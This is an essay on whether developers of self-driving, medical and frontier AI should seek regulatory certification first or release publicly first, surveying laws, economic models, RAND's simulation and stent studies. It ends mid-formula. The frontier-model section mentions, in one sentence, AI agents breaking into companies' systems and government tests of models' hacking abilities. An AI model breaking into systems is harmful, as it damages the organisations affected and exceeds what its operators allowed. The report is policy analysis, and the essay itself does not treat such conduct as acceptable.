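# Certification First or Public Release First: Which Strategy Wins Adoption of High-Stakes AI

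## What the two strategies are and how the law permits each

In December 2021, Germany's motor authority approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that lets the driver look away from the road in slow motorway traffic. Customers could buy it only after that approval. By then, Tesla had been sending Full Self-Driving, software that steers through city streets while the driver watches it, to some American customers for more than a year. Tesla released it as a "beta", without any regulator's approval.

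Developers of high-stakes AI tend to follow one of two strategies. Such AI includes systems for driving and medical diagnosis and, lately, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Certification first means getting a regulator's approval for a stated use before customers may use the system. Public release first means giving customers the system before any regulator has approved it, then fixing the problems that appear in use. The argument for certification is that approval reassures buyers and some faults surface before anyone gets hurt. The argument for early release is that the developer wins customers and learns things from millions of hours of real use that testing would not have shown. Both arguments could be right, but for different products.

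Certification covers only a stated use. Drive Pilot's first approval was limited to motorways at up to 60 km/h, so Mercedes had certified a much narrower system than the one Tesla was releasing.

Staged release lies between the two strategies. The developer widens access in steps (testers, selected users, a few cities, everyone), with a check at each step. This is a cautious form of public release first if the company does the checking itself, but it comes close to certification first if a regulator can refuse the next step.

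### Cars

The rules for a car depend on its automation level, on a scale defined by the engineering society SAE from 0 (no automation) to 5 (drives itself anywhere). Levels 2 to 4 are at issue here.

| Level | What the person at the wheel must do | Who answers for the driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Supervise all the time | The driver |
| 3 | May look away, but must take over on request | Depends on the country, and on whether the system had asked the driver to take over |
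| 4 | Nothing, within set conditions such as an area or a speed | Mainly the company behind the system |

The law on who is responsible is simpler at Level 2 than at Level 3. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, describes Tesla's supervised software as a system that can take over many driving tasks, with hands off the wheel, while the driver stays responsible throughout. At Level 3, German law lets drivers turn away from the traffic but requires them to stay alert enough to take the wheel back. The car's insurer compensates victims in any case and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In the United States, state law determines who is responsible.

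The maker assigns the level by declaring what it designed the system to do. Two similarly capable systems can therefore fall under different laws if one maker tells the driver to keep watching and the other does not. A company that releases supervised software early usually leaves the blame for a crash with its customer, at least at first, while a company that certifies an eyes-off system takes on some of that blame. Any comparison of the two strategies in cars therefore partly compares who is liable.

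American federal law has no approval step for vehicles. Under the Safety Act, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces, each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, a system called self-certification (NHTSA, 2020). NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of its compliance office, sets out how the agency checks vehicles afterwards. Every year the agency picks vehicles at random, buys them from ordinary dealers to get what a consumer would get, and pays independent laboratories to test them. An apparent failure starts an investigation, in which the manufacturer may examine the failed car and question the laboratory's staff. The agency may then tell the manufacturer in writing that a recall is needed. A manufacturer that still does nothing faces a public hearing and a formal decision.

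All of this tests cars against written standards. Those on the 2013 list range from windscreen wipers to roof strength, and none covers software that steers, so a maker of driving software has had little to certify against. The agency regulates such software mainly through its power to pursue safety defects, which it generally uses after a fault has appeared on the road.

Europe works the other way round. Under type approval, an authority such as RDW must approve a vehicle or a feature before anyone may sell it. The difficulty is that an authority needs a rule to approve against. Drive Pilot had one, because a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping had come into force in January 2021. For technology that existing rules do not allow, there is an exemption route, Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, whose text stands in *Chapter VII New Technologies or New Concepts*. It runs roughly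 like this:

1. The manufacturer explains why its technology is incompatible with the rules, and presents test results that prove at least an equivalent level of safety.
2. A national authority may then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. Authorities in other member states may accept it if they say so in writing.
3. The European Commission decides whether to authorise approval for the whole Union, after a vote of the member states. It may attach restrictions, such as a cap on the number of vehicles.
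4. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval lapses six months later, though cars that the maker built under it may still go on sale where it was accepted.

A full approval lasts at least 36 months. The Article 39 route somewhat resembles staged release, since drivers in one country can use the system while the rest of Europe decides whether to accept it. RDW used this route for Tesla's supervised software after more than a year and a half of testing, and Ford holds an Article 39 approval for hands-free motorway driving. The *Draft Guideline regarding Safety Technology for Automated Vehicles* (2018) limits the route in principle to series production and leaves prototypes and small runs to national procedures.

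Some American states also require their own permit for driverless cars. California's rules, which the state revised in April 2026, are the most detailed example. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy truck.

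Those mileages are too small to show that a car rarely kills. American traffic produces very roughly one death per 80 million miles, so a fleet that drove as well as people do would average about a thousandth of a death per 100,000 miles. The miles can show whether the car copes with ordinary streets at all. To judge safety beyond that, the state relies on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence. According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the argument must address at least 14 areas and the DMV will judge its substance, whereas the federal agency only invites voluntary self-assessments and does not comment on them. To grant a deployment permit, the DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

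Even after a company has a permit, seven kinds of change, including changes to the days the cars operate, require a modified permit, which takes more mileage and paperwork. California's Public Utilities Commission also regulates robotaxi companies. A company must prove that it can pay damages. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can send the company a notice, which it has 72 hours to answer. These rules do not apply to Level 2 systems, because California's permits start at Level 3. A company can therefore sell a system that needs a supervising driver the same week it finishes the software.

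### Medical software

Certification first is the default in American medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software through the same three routes as other devices, which its *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* lists. Under the 510(k) route, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that have low or moderate risk and no predicate. Premarket approval, the most stringent route according to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, is for devices that sustain life or pose a potential, unreasonable risk of injury.

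The De Novo route reduces any first-mover advantage, meaning the lasting gain in share, data or reputation from entering a market before others. The FDA aims to decide within 150 review days, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, but days spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions, up to 180, don't count. Once the agency grants the request, the new device can serve as a predicate for later ones of the same type, so the pioneer pays for the evidence and its rivals follow by the shorter 510(k) route.

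These routes are a poor fit for software that keeps changing, and the FDA acknowledges that it did not design them for adaptive AI. Its partial answer, final since December 2024, is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future updates in its application. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those updates without a new submission each time. This lets the maker of a certified product do some of the learning from use that is supposed to be the advantage of releasing early.

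A good deal of health software never enters any of the three routes. The first way out is for software that advises clinicians. Under a 2016 statute, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets it, such software is not a device at all if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace;
- it works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single lab results or published guidelines;
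- it offers recommendations to a health professional and does not direct that person's judgement;
- the professional can check the basis of a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements on software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it needs review. Software may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, but software that reads the scan itself is a device. Software that advises patients is also a device, though the agency has policies of not enforcing its requirements on some low-risk products of this kind.

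The heart-risk example rests on "enforcement discretion", which is weaker than an exemption. The product may still legally be a device, but the FDA does not expect the maker to submit it for review or even to register it (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The agency could reverse this policy without new legislation. It was quick to loosen its rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued its revised guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of that size. By 29 January it had replaced the decision-support document with another version.

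Makers can also release wellness products without FDA review. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products for purposes such as sleep, fitness and stress, and now includes some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose through the skin. The maker must not name a disease, set clinical thresholds, prompt treatment or advertise "medical grade" accuracy. The FDA warns that falling under the policy does not show that a product is safe or works.

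So public release first is possible in medicine, provided the maker is careful about what it claims. Chatbots that people use for emotional support are the clearest example. The law firm Orrick observed in *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) that the FDA had not yet cleared any mental health tool built on generative AI, while such chatbots were already on the market.

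### Frontier models

As of late 2026, most countries required no approval before a company released a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission, assess risks and report serious incidents, but the Commission does not license releases.

China is the main exception. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. A company that builds on a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter registration with the local internet regulator. This resembles certification first, but unlike the FDA's review, the assessment focuses much more on what the model may say than on whether it does a particular job well.

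Elsewhere, the nearest equivalent is voluntary pre-release testing. The developer gives a government institute access to the model, the institute tests it for particular dangerous abilities, and the developer decides how to respond to the results. The United States widened this arrangement during 2026. In May its Commerce Department signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said that renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A presidential order followed in June. It gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House completed the framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The framework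 covers the models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

For now, a frontier developer that tests with a government before launch is doing staged release with an outside examiner who has no veto, which is hard to call certification. Customers cannot find out what standard a model met because the White House finished its testing framework but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The testers' independence is also in doubt. Officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had been told to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (November 2026). Access to models also depends on politics. Washington had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then reversed itself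 in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on the Telegraph.

### What counts as winning, and how to measure it

Market share is the fraction of customers, or of use, that goes to a product. Cars sold, subscriptions, paid rides, hospitals and weekly users are all reasonable counts, but they can give different results because, for example, a driver may own the system and never switch it on.

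An incident rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, such as crashes per million miles or missed diagnoses per thousand scans. Chatbots have no agreed unit of exposure. Reporting duties also differ in a way that makes some products look safer than they are. Robotaxi companies in California must report collisions and miles, while the FDA's wellness policy lifts the duty to report injuries along with the duty to seek review. A wellness app may have a clean record only because nobody had to report injuries.

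Regulatory backlash means bans, recalls, investigations, lawsuits or stricter rules that follow harm from a released product. Researchers can count these, measure how soon after release they occur, and record whether they affect only the company at fault or its whole industry. But recalls are the usual way to correct faults under self-certification, while type approval resolves many of the same faults privately before sale. A public-release-first strategy would therefore lead to more recalls even if the cars were equally safe.

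Lasting public trust is the hardest of the four to measure. Surveys can track it by putting the same question to people year after year, but a poll taken in the week of a crash does not measure lasting trust. Survey answers can be checked against behaviour, such as whether customers pay extra for a certified product and whether they come back after a well-publicised failure.

Even with good measurements, comparing a certified product with an early-released one can give the wrong answer. Suppose a product would have outcome Y1 under certification first and Y0 under public release first. The effect of the strategy on that product is Y1 − Y0, and nobody ever sees both. What the figures give is the average Y1 of the products whose makers certified, minus the average Y0 of the products whose makers did not. That difference has two parts:

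observed difference = (average Y1 − Y0 among the certified products) + (average Y0 the certified products would have had − average Y0 of the others)

The second bracket is the selection effect, which comes from differences between the products in each group and would exist regardless of the strategy's effect. It is probably large for cars. Drive Pilot was a traffic-jam system sold as an option on an old luxury brand's expensive saloons, while Full Self-Driving ran on almost any road and came from a company with a very different following. A system that works only in slow traffic will have few deadly crashes under either strategy. Matching products by name does not help much, because Tesla's European and American versions run different software, and RDW warns against comparing them.

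Failed products distort the comparison further because they drop out of the data. Imagine that ten developers release early. Eight withdraw after bad accidents, and the other two each end up with 30% of the market. Five more developers certify first and get 8% each. Anyone who compares only the products still on sale will see 30% against 8% and recommend releasing early, even though the ten developers who released early averaged only 6%.

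Failed products also go missing from the record under certification, but at an earlier stage. The FDA publishes summaries of the De Novo requests it grants, but it does not post the requests that companies withdraw. A start-up that runs out of money halfway through review will appear in neither the sales figures nor the safety record.

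## Models of when to test first and when to release first

Economists can avoid the selection effect by holding a product fixed in a model and changing only the rules. But the conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions, and most of these models leave out something that matters a lot for AI.

Early release brings revenue and data, but it also exposes people to the product's faults, and the developer may have to withdraw the product or pay damages. The amount of risk worth taking depends heavily on how quickly someone can undo a mistake. Over ten years, a hypothetical product would benefit society by 1 a year if it is good and cost society 9 a year if it is bad. If nobody can withdraw it, releasing it makes sense only when the chance that it is good exceeds 90%. If bad products reliably come off the market after one year, the required chance falls to about 47%, because the possible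 loss is then 9 instead of 90.

### Learning before and after launch

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) presents a fuller model in which learning continues after launch. The product is either good or bad for society. The firm and the regulator see the same evidence and assign the same probability to the product being good.

1. Before launch, the firm pays for tests. The results form a noisy stream that drifts upwards if the product is good and downwards if it is bad, and the belief moves with them.
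2. If the belief falls to a lower bar, the firm gives up. If it rises to an upper bar, the product goes on sale.
3. Sales produce more evidence, faster or slower than the tests did. This evidence is free, except that a bad product does harm for as long as people use it.
4. If the belief falls to a withdrawal bar, the product comes off the market for good.

For a planner who cares about everyone, the withdrawal bar lies between the other two, so it can be right to keep selling a product on evidence that would have been too weak to launch it. The planner can learn more before launch without exposing the public, but after launch the only alternative to selling the product is to withdraw it permanently.

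In the model, a firm earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would skip testing, launch at once and never withdraw. The firm also does not capture all the benefit of a good product. A vaccine, for example, protects people who never bought it. Most of the results depend on the size of this uncaptured benefit, which economists call a positive externality.

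Henry and colleagues compare three ways of correcting the firm's incentives. In all three, the firm decides how long to keep paying for tests.

| Regime | Who decides on launch | Who decides on withdrawal | What a bad product costs the firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | Firm | Firm | Damages for as long as it sells the product |
| Withdrawal rule | Firm | Regulator | Sales after the withdrawal |
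| Authorization | Regulator | Regulator | Sales after the withdrawal, or all sales if it never gets approval |

Certification first is authorization. American rules for driving software combine liability with a withdrawal rule.

When a firm collects all of a product's benefit, full liability for harm leads it to make the choices the planner would. When some of the benefit goes to others, full liability is too harsh, because the firm bears every loss from a bad product but gets only part of the gain from a good one. The best damages are then lower than the harm, but even at that level the firm gives up on uncertain products too soon and launches the rest too early.

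Under a withdrawal rule, the firm pays nothing for the harm it does before the regulator withdraws the product. The product is therefore worth more to the firm than under a liability rule that leads to withdrawal at the same point, so the firm tests for longer before giving up. But if testing is cheap, it also launches on weaker evidence.

Under authorization, the regulator sets the launch bar directly but cannot make a firm continue testing. If the uncollected benefit is small, the firm tests for too long, hoping that a lucky run of results will get a doubtful product approved. If it is large, the firm gives up too soon. When the benefit is small, the regulator should therefore set the launch and withdrawal bars where the planner would and add some liability to discourage hopeless testing. When it is large, the regulator should drop liability and lower both bars. If only one of the two tools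 is available, liability is better for small uncollected benefits and authorization for large ones.

This would suggest fairly lenient certification for a diagnostic tool that helps contain infections, and liability for a motorway convenience feature that mainly benefits the car's owner. But liability helps only if the firm pays. With Level 2 automation the driver stays responsible, so the maker may expect to pay far less than in the model.

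Henry and colleagues think real regulation roughly fits their results. They point out that a drug takes an average of twelve years to get from preclinical testing to FDA approval, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration authorised the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. Aircraft makers face a greater threat of liability than drug makers. The 737 MAX is a weak example of sensible leniency, though, because two of the planes crashed. A bigger limitation for AI is that the model leaves out customers' reactions to bad news, the firm's reputation and competition from rivals.

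### When the developer and the regulator disagree

AI developers and regulators often disagree about how dangerous a product is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this disagreement. It assumes that developers consider harm less likely than the rest of society does, and that the regulator cannot tell what a developer believes.

The model has two periods and one developer, who could sell to N households. Each user gains something from the product but also imposes a little harm on everybody. In the first period the developer decides how many people get it. A trial with more users is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is:

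chance of learning = (users in the trial / κ)^α

Here κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so the first few users add the most to the chance of an answer. In the second period the developer sees what the trial revealed, then releases the product to everyone or withdraws it.

The developer weighs its revenue against whatever part of the harm falls on itself. A planner counts the harm to all N households. The developer therefore releases some products immediately that the planner would try out first, and when it does run a trial, the trial is too big. The best trial size, for either of them, is

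users = κ × (α × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ

where Λ compares the future gain expected from learning with the loss expected from each user now. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that there are a million households, κ is 100,000 and α is 0.5. A planner whose Λ is 0.05 would choose 6,250 users. A developer whose Λ is 0.10 would choose 25,000. So if the developer is twice as hopeful, it exposes four times as many people.

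Economists' usual remedy is to charge the firm for the harm it causes. That works if everyone agrees about the risk. But a developer who thinks harm is unlikely expects a small bill and releases anyway. The regulator could instead charge in advance for expected harm, but it would have to charge optimistic developers more, which would give every developer a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control the number of users directly, in two stages. First, it allows immediate release if uncertainty is low, and otherwise requires a trial with a cap on users. Regulators often call such a trial a sandbox. Second, it uses the trial's results to approve general release or order withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe, because even the most pessimistic developer in the model would want at least as many users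 as the cap allows. The rule also works when a firm can't pay more than it has earned. In that case, charging for harm afterwards fails even if everyone agrees about the risk.

Developers can also run the first stage voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about its risks before a wider release. In their model, a developer chooses to do this when it expects to bear enough of the harm itself. The closest legal equivalent of the full two-stage rule is probably Europe's Article 39 route, which can start in a single country.

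The case for the rule depends on the regulator being right, because Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs and assume that developers are over-optimistic. If the regulator were too fearful, the rule would keep good products in small trials or off the market. The rule also works only if a release can be reversed. When it can't, Guerreiro and colleagues propose deciding once, on present evidence, and forbidding anything whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. A developer who publishes a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is in roughly this situation, since it can't recall the copies.

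Two earlier models, which Guerreiro and colleagues summarise, reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that knowledge about the risk of disaster arrives with time, whatever anyone does, and find reasons to delay. Gans (2024) assumes that the knowledge comes from use, and finds reasons to adopt faster if adoption is reversible. Delay therefore makes more sense when laboratory tests can reveal a fault than when only customer use can, because in the second case waiting produces no new knowledge.

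### RAND's simulation of early self-driving cars

The best-known attempt to put numbers on learning from use concerns self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared two policies. One lets the cars go on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The other waits until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their 500 scenarios in detail:

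| | On sale when 10% safer | On sale when nearly perfect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| About 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | 2040 |
| Self-driving cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Selling the cars early saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in most of them over the short term too. The cars improve by driving, so they improve faster when more of them are on the road. Buyers also take decades to replace their old cars, and selling early starts that process 20 years sooner.

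Little of the gain comes from the first years. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars covered 5% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save roughly 185 people a year. Nearly all of the 1.1 million lives are saved later, so the result depends on the assumption that holding back sales delays the cars by two decades. If companies could make them nearly perfect by 2025 with test fleets alone, far fewer people would die because of the wait.

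Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that their model does not predict how fast automated vehicles will spread or improve. The user enters those figures, so "all 500 scenarios" means all the combinations of assumptions that Kalra and Groves tried.

The simulation also doesn't quite compare public release first with certification first. Its permissive policy still requires a car to be 10% safer than a human driver before anyone can buy it, so somebody has to check that it is. Kalra said there was no accepted method for doing so. RAND's earlier commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that even cars slightly worse than human drivers might save more lives in the end, if early use improved them quickly enough. It also warned of a public backlash after a crash. Kalra repeated that warning in 2017, saying a backlash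 could bring the industry to a halt. She also said the right threshold was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. The model's published list of inputs includes nothing that would make buyers or regulators react to a crash.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is a prominent critic of the argument that delaying release leads to more deaths. In Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving*, he objects that early release accepts real harm now for a benefit that is only hoped for. He also thinks autonomous cars should be compared with new conventional cars that have the latest safety equipment, not with the average car on the road, which is more than ten years old. RAND's model can accommodate the second objection because its users can set conventional cars to become safer over time. The first is harder to answer, at least for deaths. In *How Safe Is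 Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026), Koopman notes that companies report fewer severe crashes than human drivers have, but that none has driven enough miles to settle the fatality rate. He adds that a software update can invalidate a safety record that took years to build.

Koopman's more original argument is that total deaths are the wrong thing to count. He imagines that self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone killed is a child hit on a school crossing by a car that ran a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this, although it would be a large success by RAND's measure. The example is extreme, but it shows why a backlash might follow a release that saves lives on average.

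Both sides have relevant interests. Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND says that neither the spouse nor these companies influenced the report. Koopman was the main author of a safety standard, and in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) he asked Congress to make it compulsory. He also told Congress that financial and competitive pressure gives companies a huge incentive to cut corners and bet on getting lucky. RAND's simulation doesn't include competing companies, so it can't test that claim.

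### What rivals do to testing

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus model the competition in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026). They begin with one firm that splits a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. If the firm spends a fraction p of its budget on investigation, it discovers the harm with probability p, and the discovery becomes public. This leaves only 1 − p for development, so the firm is less likely to have a product at all.

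The regulator can act only once the product is on sale. If it knows the harm, it can either ban the product or allow it and impose a fine. If it doesn't know, it can investigate at its own expense. If the investigation is inconclusive, it can leave the product on sale or try to ban it as a precaution, though a court or a politician may block the ban.

Figueroa and colleagues find that whenever the fines, bans and investigation budget lead the regulator to make efficient decisions, the firm investigates nothing. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator will leave a product of unknown harm on sale, so discovering harm only gets the firm fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator will ban a product of unknown harm, which should make the firm want evidence. But the fines needed to give the regulator enough reason to investigate are so high that they take the whole profit, so the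 firm gains nothing by having the evidence.

The firm will therefore investigate only if the rules are worse in some other respect. They have to allow precautionary bans and keep fines low enough that a firm with evidence still makes money. In the numerical examples, where a good product is worth 2 to society before harm, this compromise becomes worthwhile only when expected harm reaches about 1.65. Below that, it is better to leave all the investigating to the regulator.

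In a special case of the model that is close to certification first, a firm can sell nothing without evidence and can profit if it has some. The firm then tests more than is good for society, because effort spent on evidence makes a useful product less likely to exist. Firms in the model test too little when they expect to be allowed to sell without evidence.

The next version of the model has two firms competing for the whole market. The firm with the higher score wins, and a firm's score is its spending on development plus some luck. Each firm investigates less than a lone firm would, because every pound it moves out of development helps its rival. But two firms are now investigating, and whatever either finds becomes public. The public may learn more or less than it would from one firm, depending on how much luck is involved. In the paper's example, a firm with no rival spends 47.5% of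 its budget on investigation and so has a 47.5% chance of discovering the harm.

| Role of luck (σ, the spread of the random part) | Each firm's spending on investigation | Chance that at least one firm discovers the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.181 | 32.9% |
| 1.50 | 0.269 | 46.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.292 | 49.9% |
| 2.00 | 0.308 | 52.1% |

When a small lead in development reliably wins the market, neither firm investigates and the regulator has to do all the investigating. When luck has more influence on which firm wins, a firm loses less by being careful, and the two firms together can discover more than a single firm would. They may even spend more on investigation than is efficient.

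The higher totals depend on one firm's discovery applying to the other firm's product. That is reasonable for a harm that all such products share, such as drivers who stop watching the road because the car usually drives safely on its own, but much less so for a bug in one company's software. The model also rules out concealment, and it is meant for products that are hard to change after launch, like asbestos or tobacco. A developer that can send out a corrected version overnight has more to gain from discovering a fault than the firms in this model.

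### First-mover advantage and a rival's accident

The contest in this model has a single winner, and both firms enter at the same time. In practice the early firm often has the market to itself for a while, and a later one has to win customers from it. An early lead can last because customers don't like switching from a system they have paid for and learned to use, and because their use produces data that can improve the product and attract more customers. But the follower can copy what the pioneer learned, including from its accidents. In American medicine the follower can also use the pioneer's approval as its predicate, and pioneers there have waited longer for approval than the firms that followed them. The pioneer's later share could therefore be well above half, or below it.

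A made-up example shows how much the early firm's market share matters compared with the risk of an accident. A market is worth 1 a year for ten years, and certification takes two years. One firm releases early, has the market to itself for two years and then keeps 60% of it. The other certifies first and gets the remaining 40%. With probability q, an accident after year two removes the early firm, and the certified firm takes the whole market.

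- The early firm expects 2 + (0.6 × 8)(1 − q) = 2 + 4.8(1 − q).
- The certified firm expects (0.4 × 8)(1 − q) + 8q = 3.2 + 4.8q.

The two expected values are equal when q is 37.5%. If the firms split the later market evenly, the early firm expects 2 + 4(1 − q) and the rival expects 4 + 4q, so the break-even q falls to 25%. In general, if certification takes d of the ten years and the early firm then keeps a share s of the later market, the break-even q is 1 − (10 − 2d) / (2s(10 − d)).

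| Early firm's later share | Certification takes 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 11% | 25% | 43% |
| 60% | 26% | 37.5% | 52% |
| 80% | 44% | 53% | 64% |

Faster certification makes early release less attractive, even if the penalty for accidents stays the same. One extra year of waiting affects the choice between testing first and releasing first about as much as ten points of market share do.

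These figures show which firm ends up richer, but to choose a strategy a firm has to compare its own two options, and the better one depends on what its rival does. If the rival certifies, certifying too is worth 4, because neither firm sells anything for two years and they split the market afterwards. Releasing early is better than that whenever q is below about 58%. If the rival releases early, certifying is worth 3.2 + 4.8q. Releasing as well is worth 5 − 4q², assuming that the firms share the market from the start and have independent accidents, and is better only when q is below 30%. So below 30% both firms release early, and above 58% both certify. In between, one firm does better to release early and the other to certify, even though both face the same risk.

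All of this assumes that customers move to the certified product after an accident. They might instead conclude that the whole technology is dangerous, or the regulator might restrict everyone. If the accident closes the market to both firms, the careful firm expects only 3.2(1 − q), and the early firm is ahead at every value of q. Even if the accident is certain, the early firm has had two years of revenue and the careful firm has had none. Once its rival has released early, the careful firm also does better by releasing early, because the rival's accident would close the market to it anyway.

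A regulator that answers one company's crash by restricting the whole industry takes away the reward for certifying. Regulators have sometimes suspended a single company's permit and sometimes tightened the rules for all, and these responses give the next developer very different incentives. Partial spillovers also raise the break-even, from 37.5% to about 64% if the accident halves the market left for the certified firm. If the accident destroys more than three quarters of that market, the certified firm never catches up. A certified firm therefore has good reason to make sure the public can tell its product from its rival's, which is easier when the accident came from something only the rival does than when both products rely on the same kind of AI.

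The example also assumes that the certified product never fails, which favors certification. If that product had a 10% chance of failing after year two, and the early firm then took the whole market if it was still there, the break-even would rise to about 45%. The assumption of a constant market favors early release, because new technologies usually start small. If the first two years were each worth only a quarter as much as a later year, the break-even would fall to about 22%. The calculations count only the firms' revenue and leave out the harm to people hurt in the accident, so a release that benefits the firm can still be a bad one.

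## Medical devices under stricter and looser approval rules

The models in the previous section assume a value for test results. Medical devices make it possible to estimate that value. Europe and the United States have held similar devices to different standards at the same time, and the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types of device but not others. The reasons for these differences often had little to do with the quality of the devices, so the comparisons are less distorted by the selection effect.

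None of the three main studies concerns AI, and most of their comparisons are between heavy and lighter review. Only one rule change, in which the FDA stopped reviewing some low-risk devices altogether, comes close to a public-release-first strategy.

### Heart stents in Europe and America

A coronary stent, a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open, belongs to Class III, the highest-risk class of device. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) uses monthly stent prices and quantities from 2004 to 2013 at 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in five European countries. In those years a maker could sell a stent in Europe once a "notified body", a private organisation supervised by member states, had certified that the stent was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required proof that the stent was effective, which usually meant a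 large randomised trial.

| | United States | Europe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |
| Stents with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median time in trials | 28 months | 19 months |

About four in five of the European stent products never reached America, and these made up 23% of the stents that European doctors used. The rest arrived ten months later on average. For drug-coated stents, the newer technology, the gap was 17 months.

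These figures show the harm from delay fairly clearly, but not the value of the trials, because the stents Americans got were better tested and also arrived later. Grennan and Town separate the effect of testing from the effect of delay by looking only at Europe. Some stents sold there were also going through American trials, and others never went through them. European doctors could already use both kinds, so they learned the trial results without the trials delaying their access. If use of the two kinds then changed differently, the trial results are the likely reason.

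Grennan and Town measured each stent's use relative to the number of examined patients who received no stent. Over two years on the market, this ratio rose about 2.7-fold for stents in American trials and by about half for the others. Use of the stents in trials also became steadier. The typical gap between a stent's use at a given age and its own average fell from 0.89 to 0.39 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a fall from 0.99 to 0.84 for the others. Doctors started out about equally uncertain about both groups, so they had as much to learn about the stents outside those trials.

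Trial results could also reduce a device's market share. Johnson & Johnson bought a stent called CoStar after small studies looked promising. The large trial for the FDA then showed that it worked less well than existing stents, and its share in Europe collapsed.

Grennan and Town checked several other explanations. Slow marketing is unlikely, because the same stents showed no such rise after their American launch, when their main trials were already over. They also found no sign of learning with balloon catheters, which face similar rules on both sides of the Atlantic. If doctors had simply taken a firm's willingness to pay for a trial as a sign of quality, the doubts about poor stents should have cleared up first, but the best and worst estimates moved towards the middle at about the same rate.

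The argument's weak point is that its estimates are imprecise. The difference between the two European groups in the growth of use is 0.56 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.34, so it could be due to chance. So could the difference in how far use settled down. The argument therefore depends on the whole pattern of results and on a model that Grennan and Town fitted to the same data.

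### How much testing is best

In that model, doctors avoid stents they are unsure about. Each extra month of trials makes them surer, but it also keeps the stent off the market for a month and costs the maker about $1.6 million. Uncertainty after T extra months of trials is

uncertainty = 1 / √(a + b + c × T)

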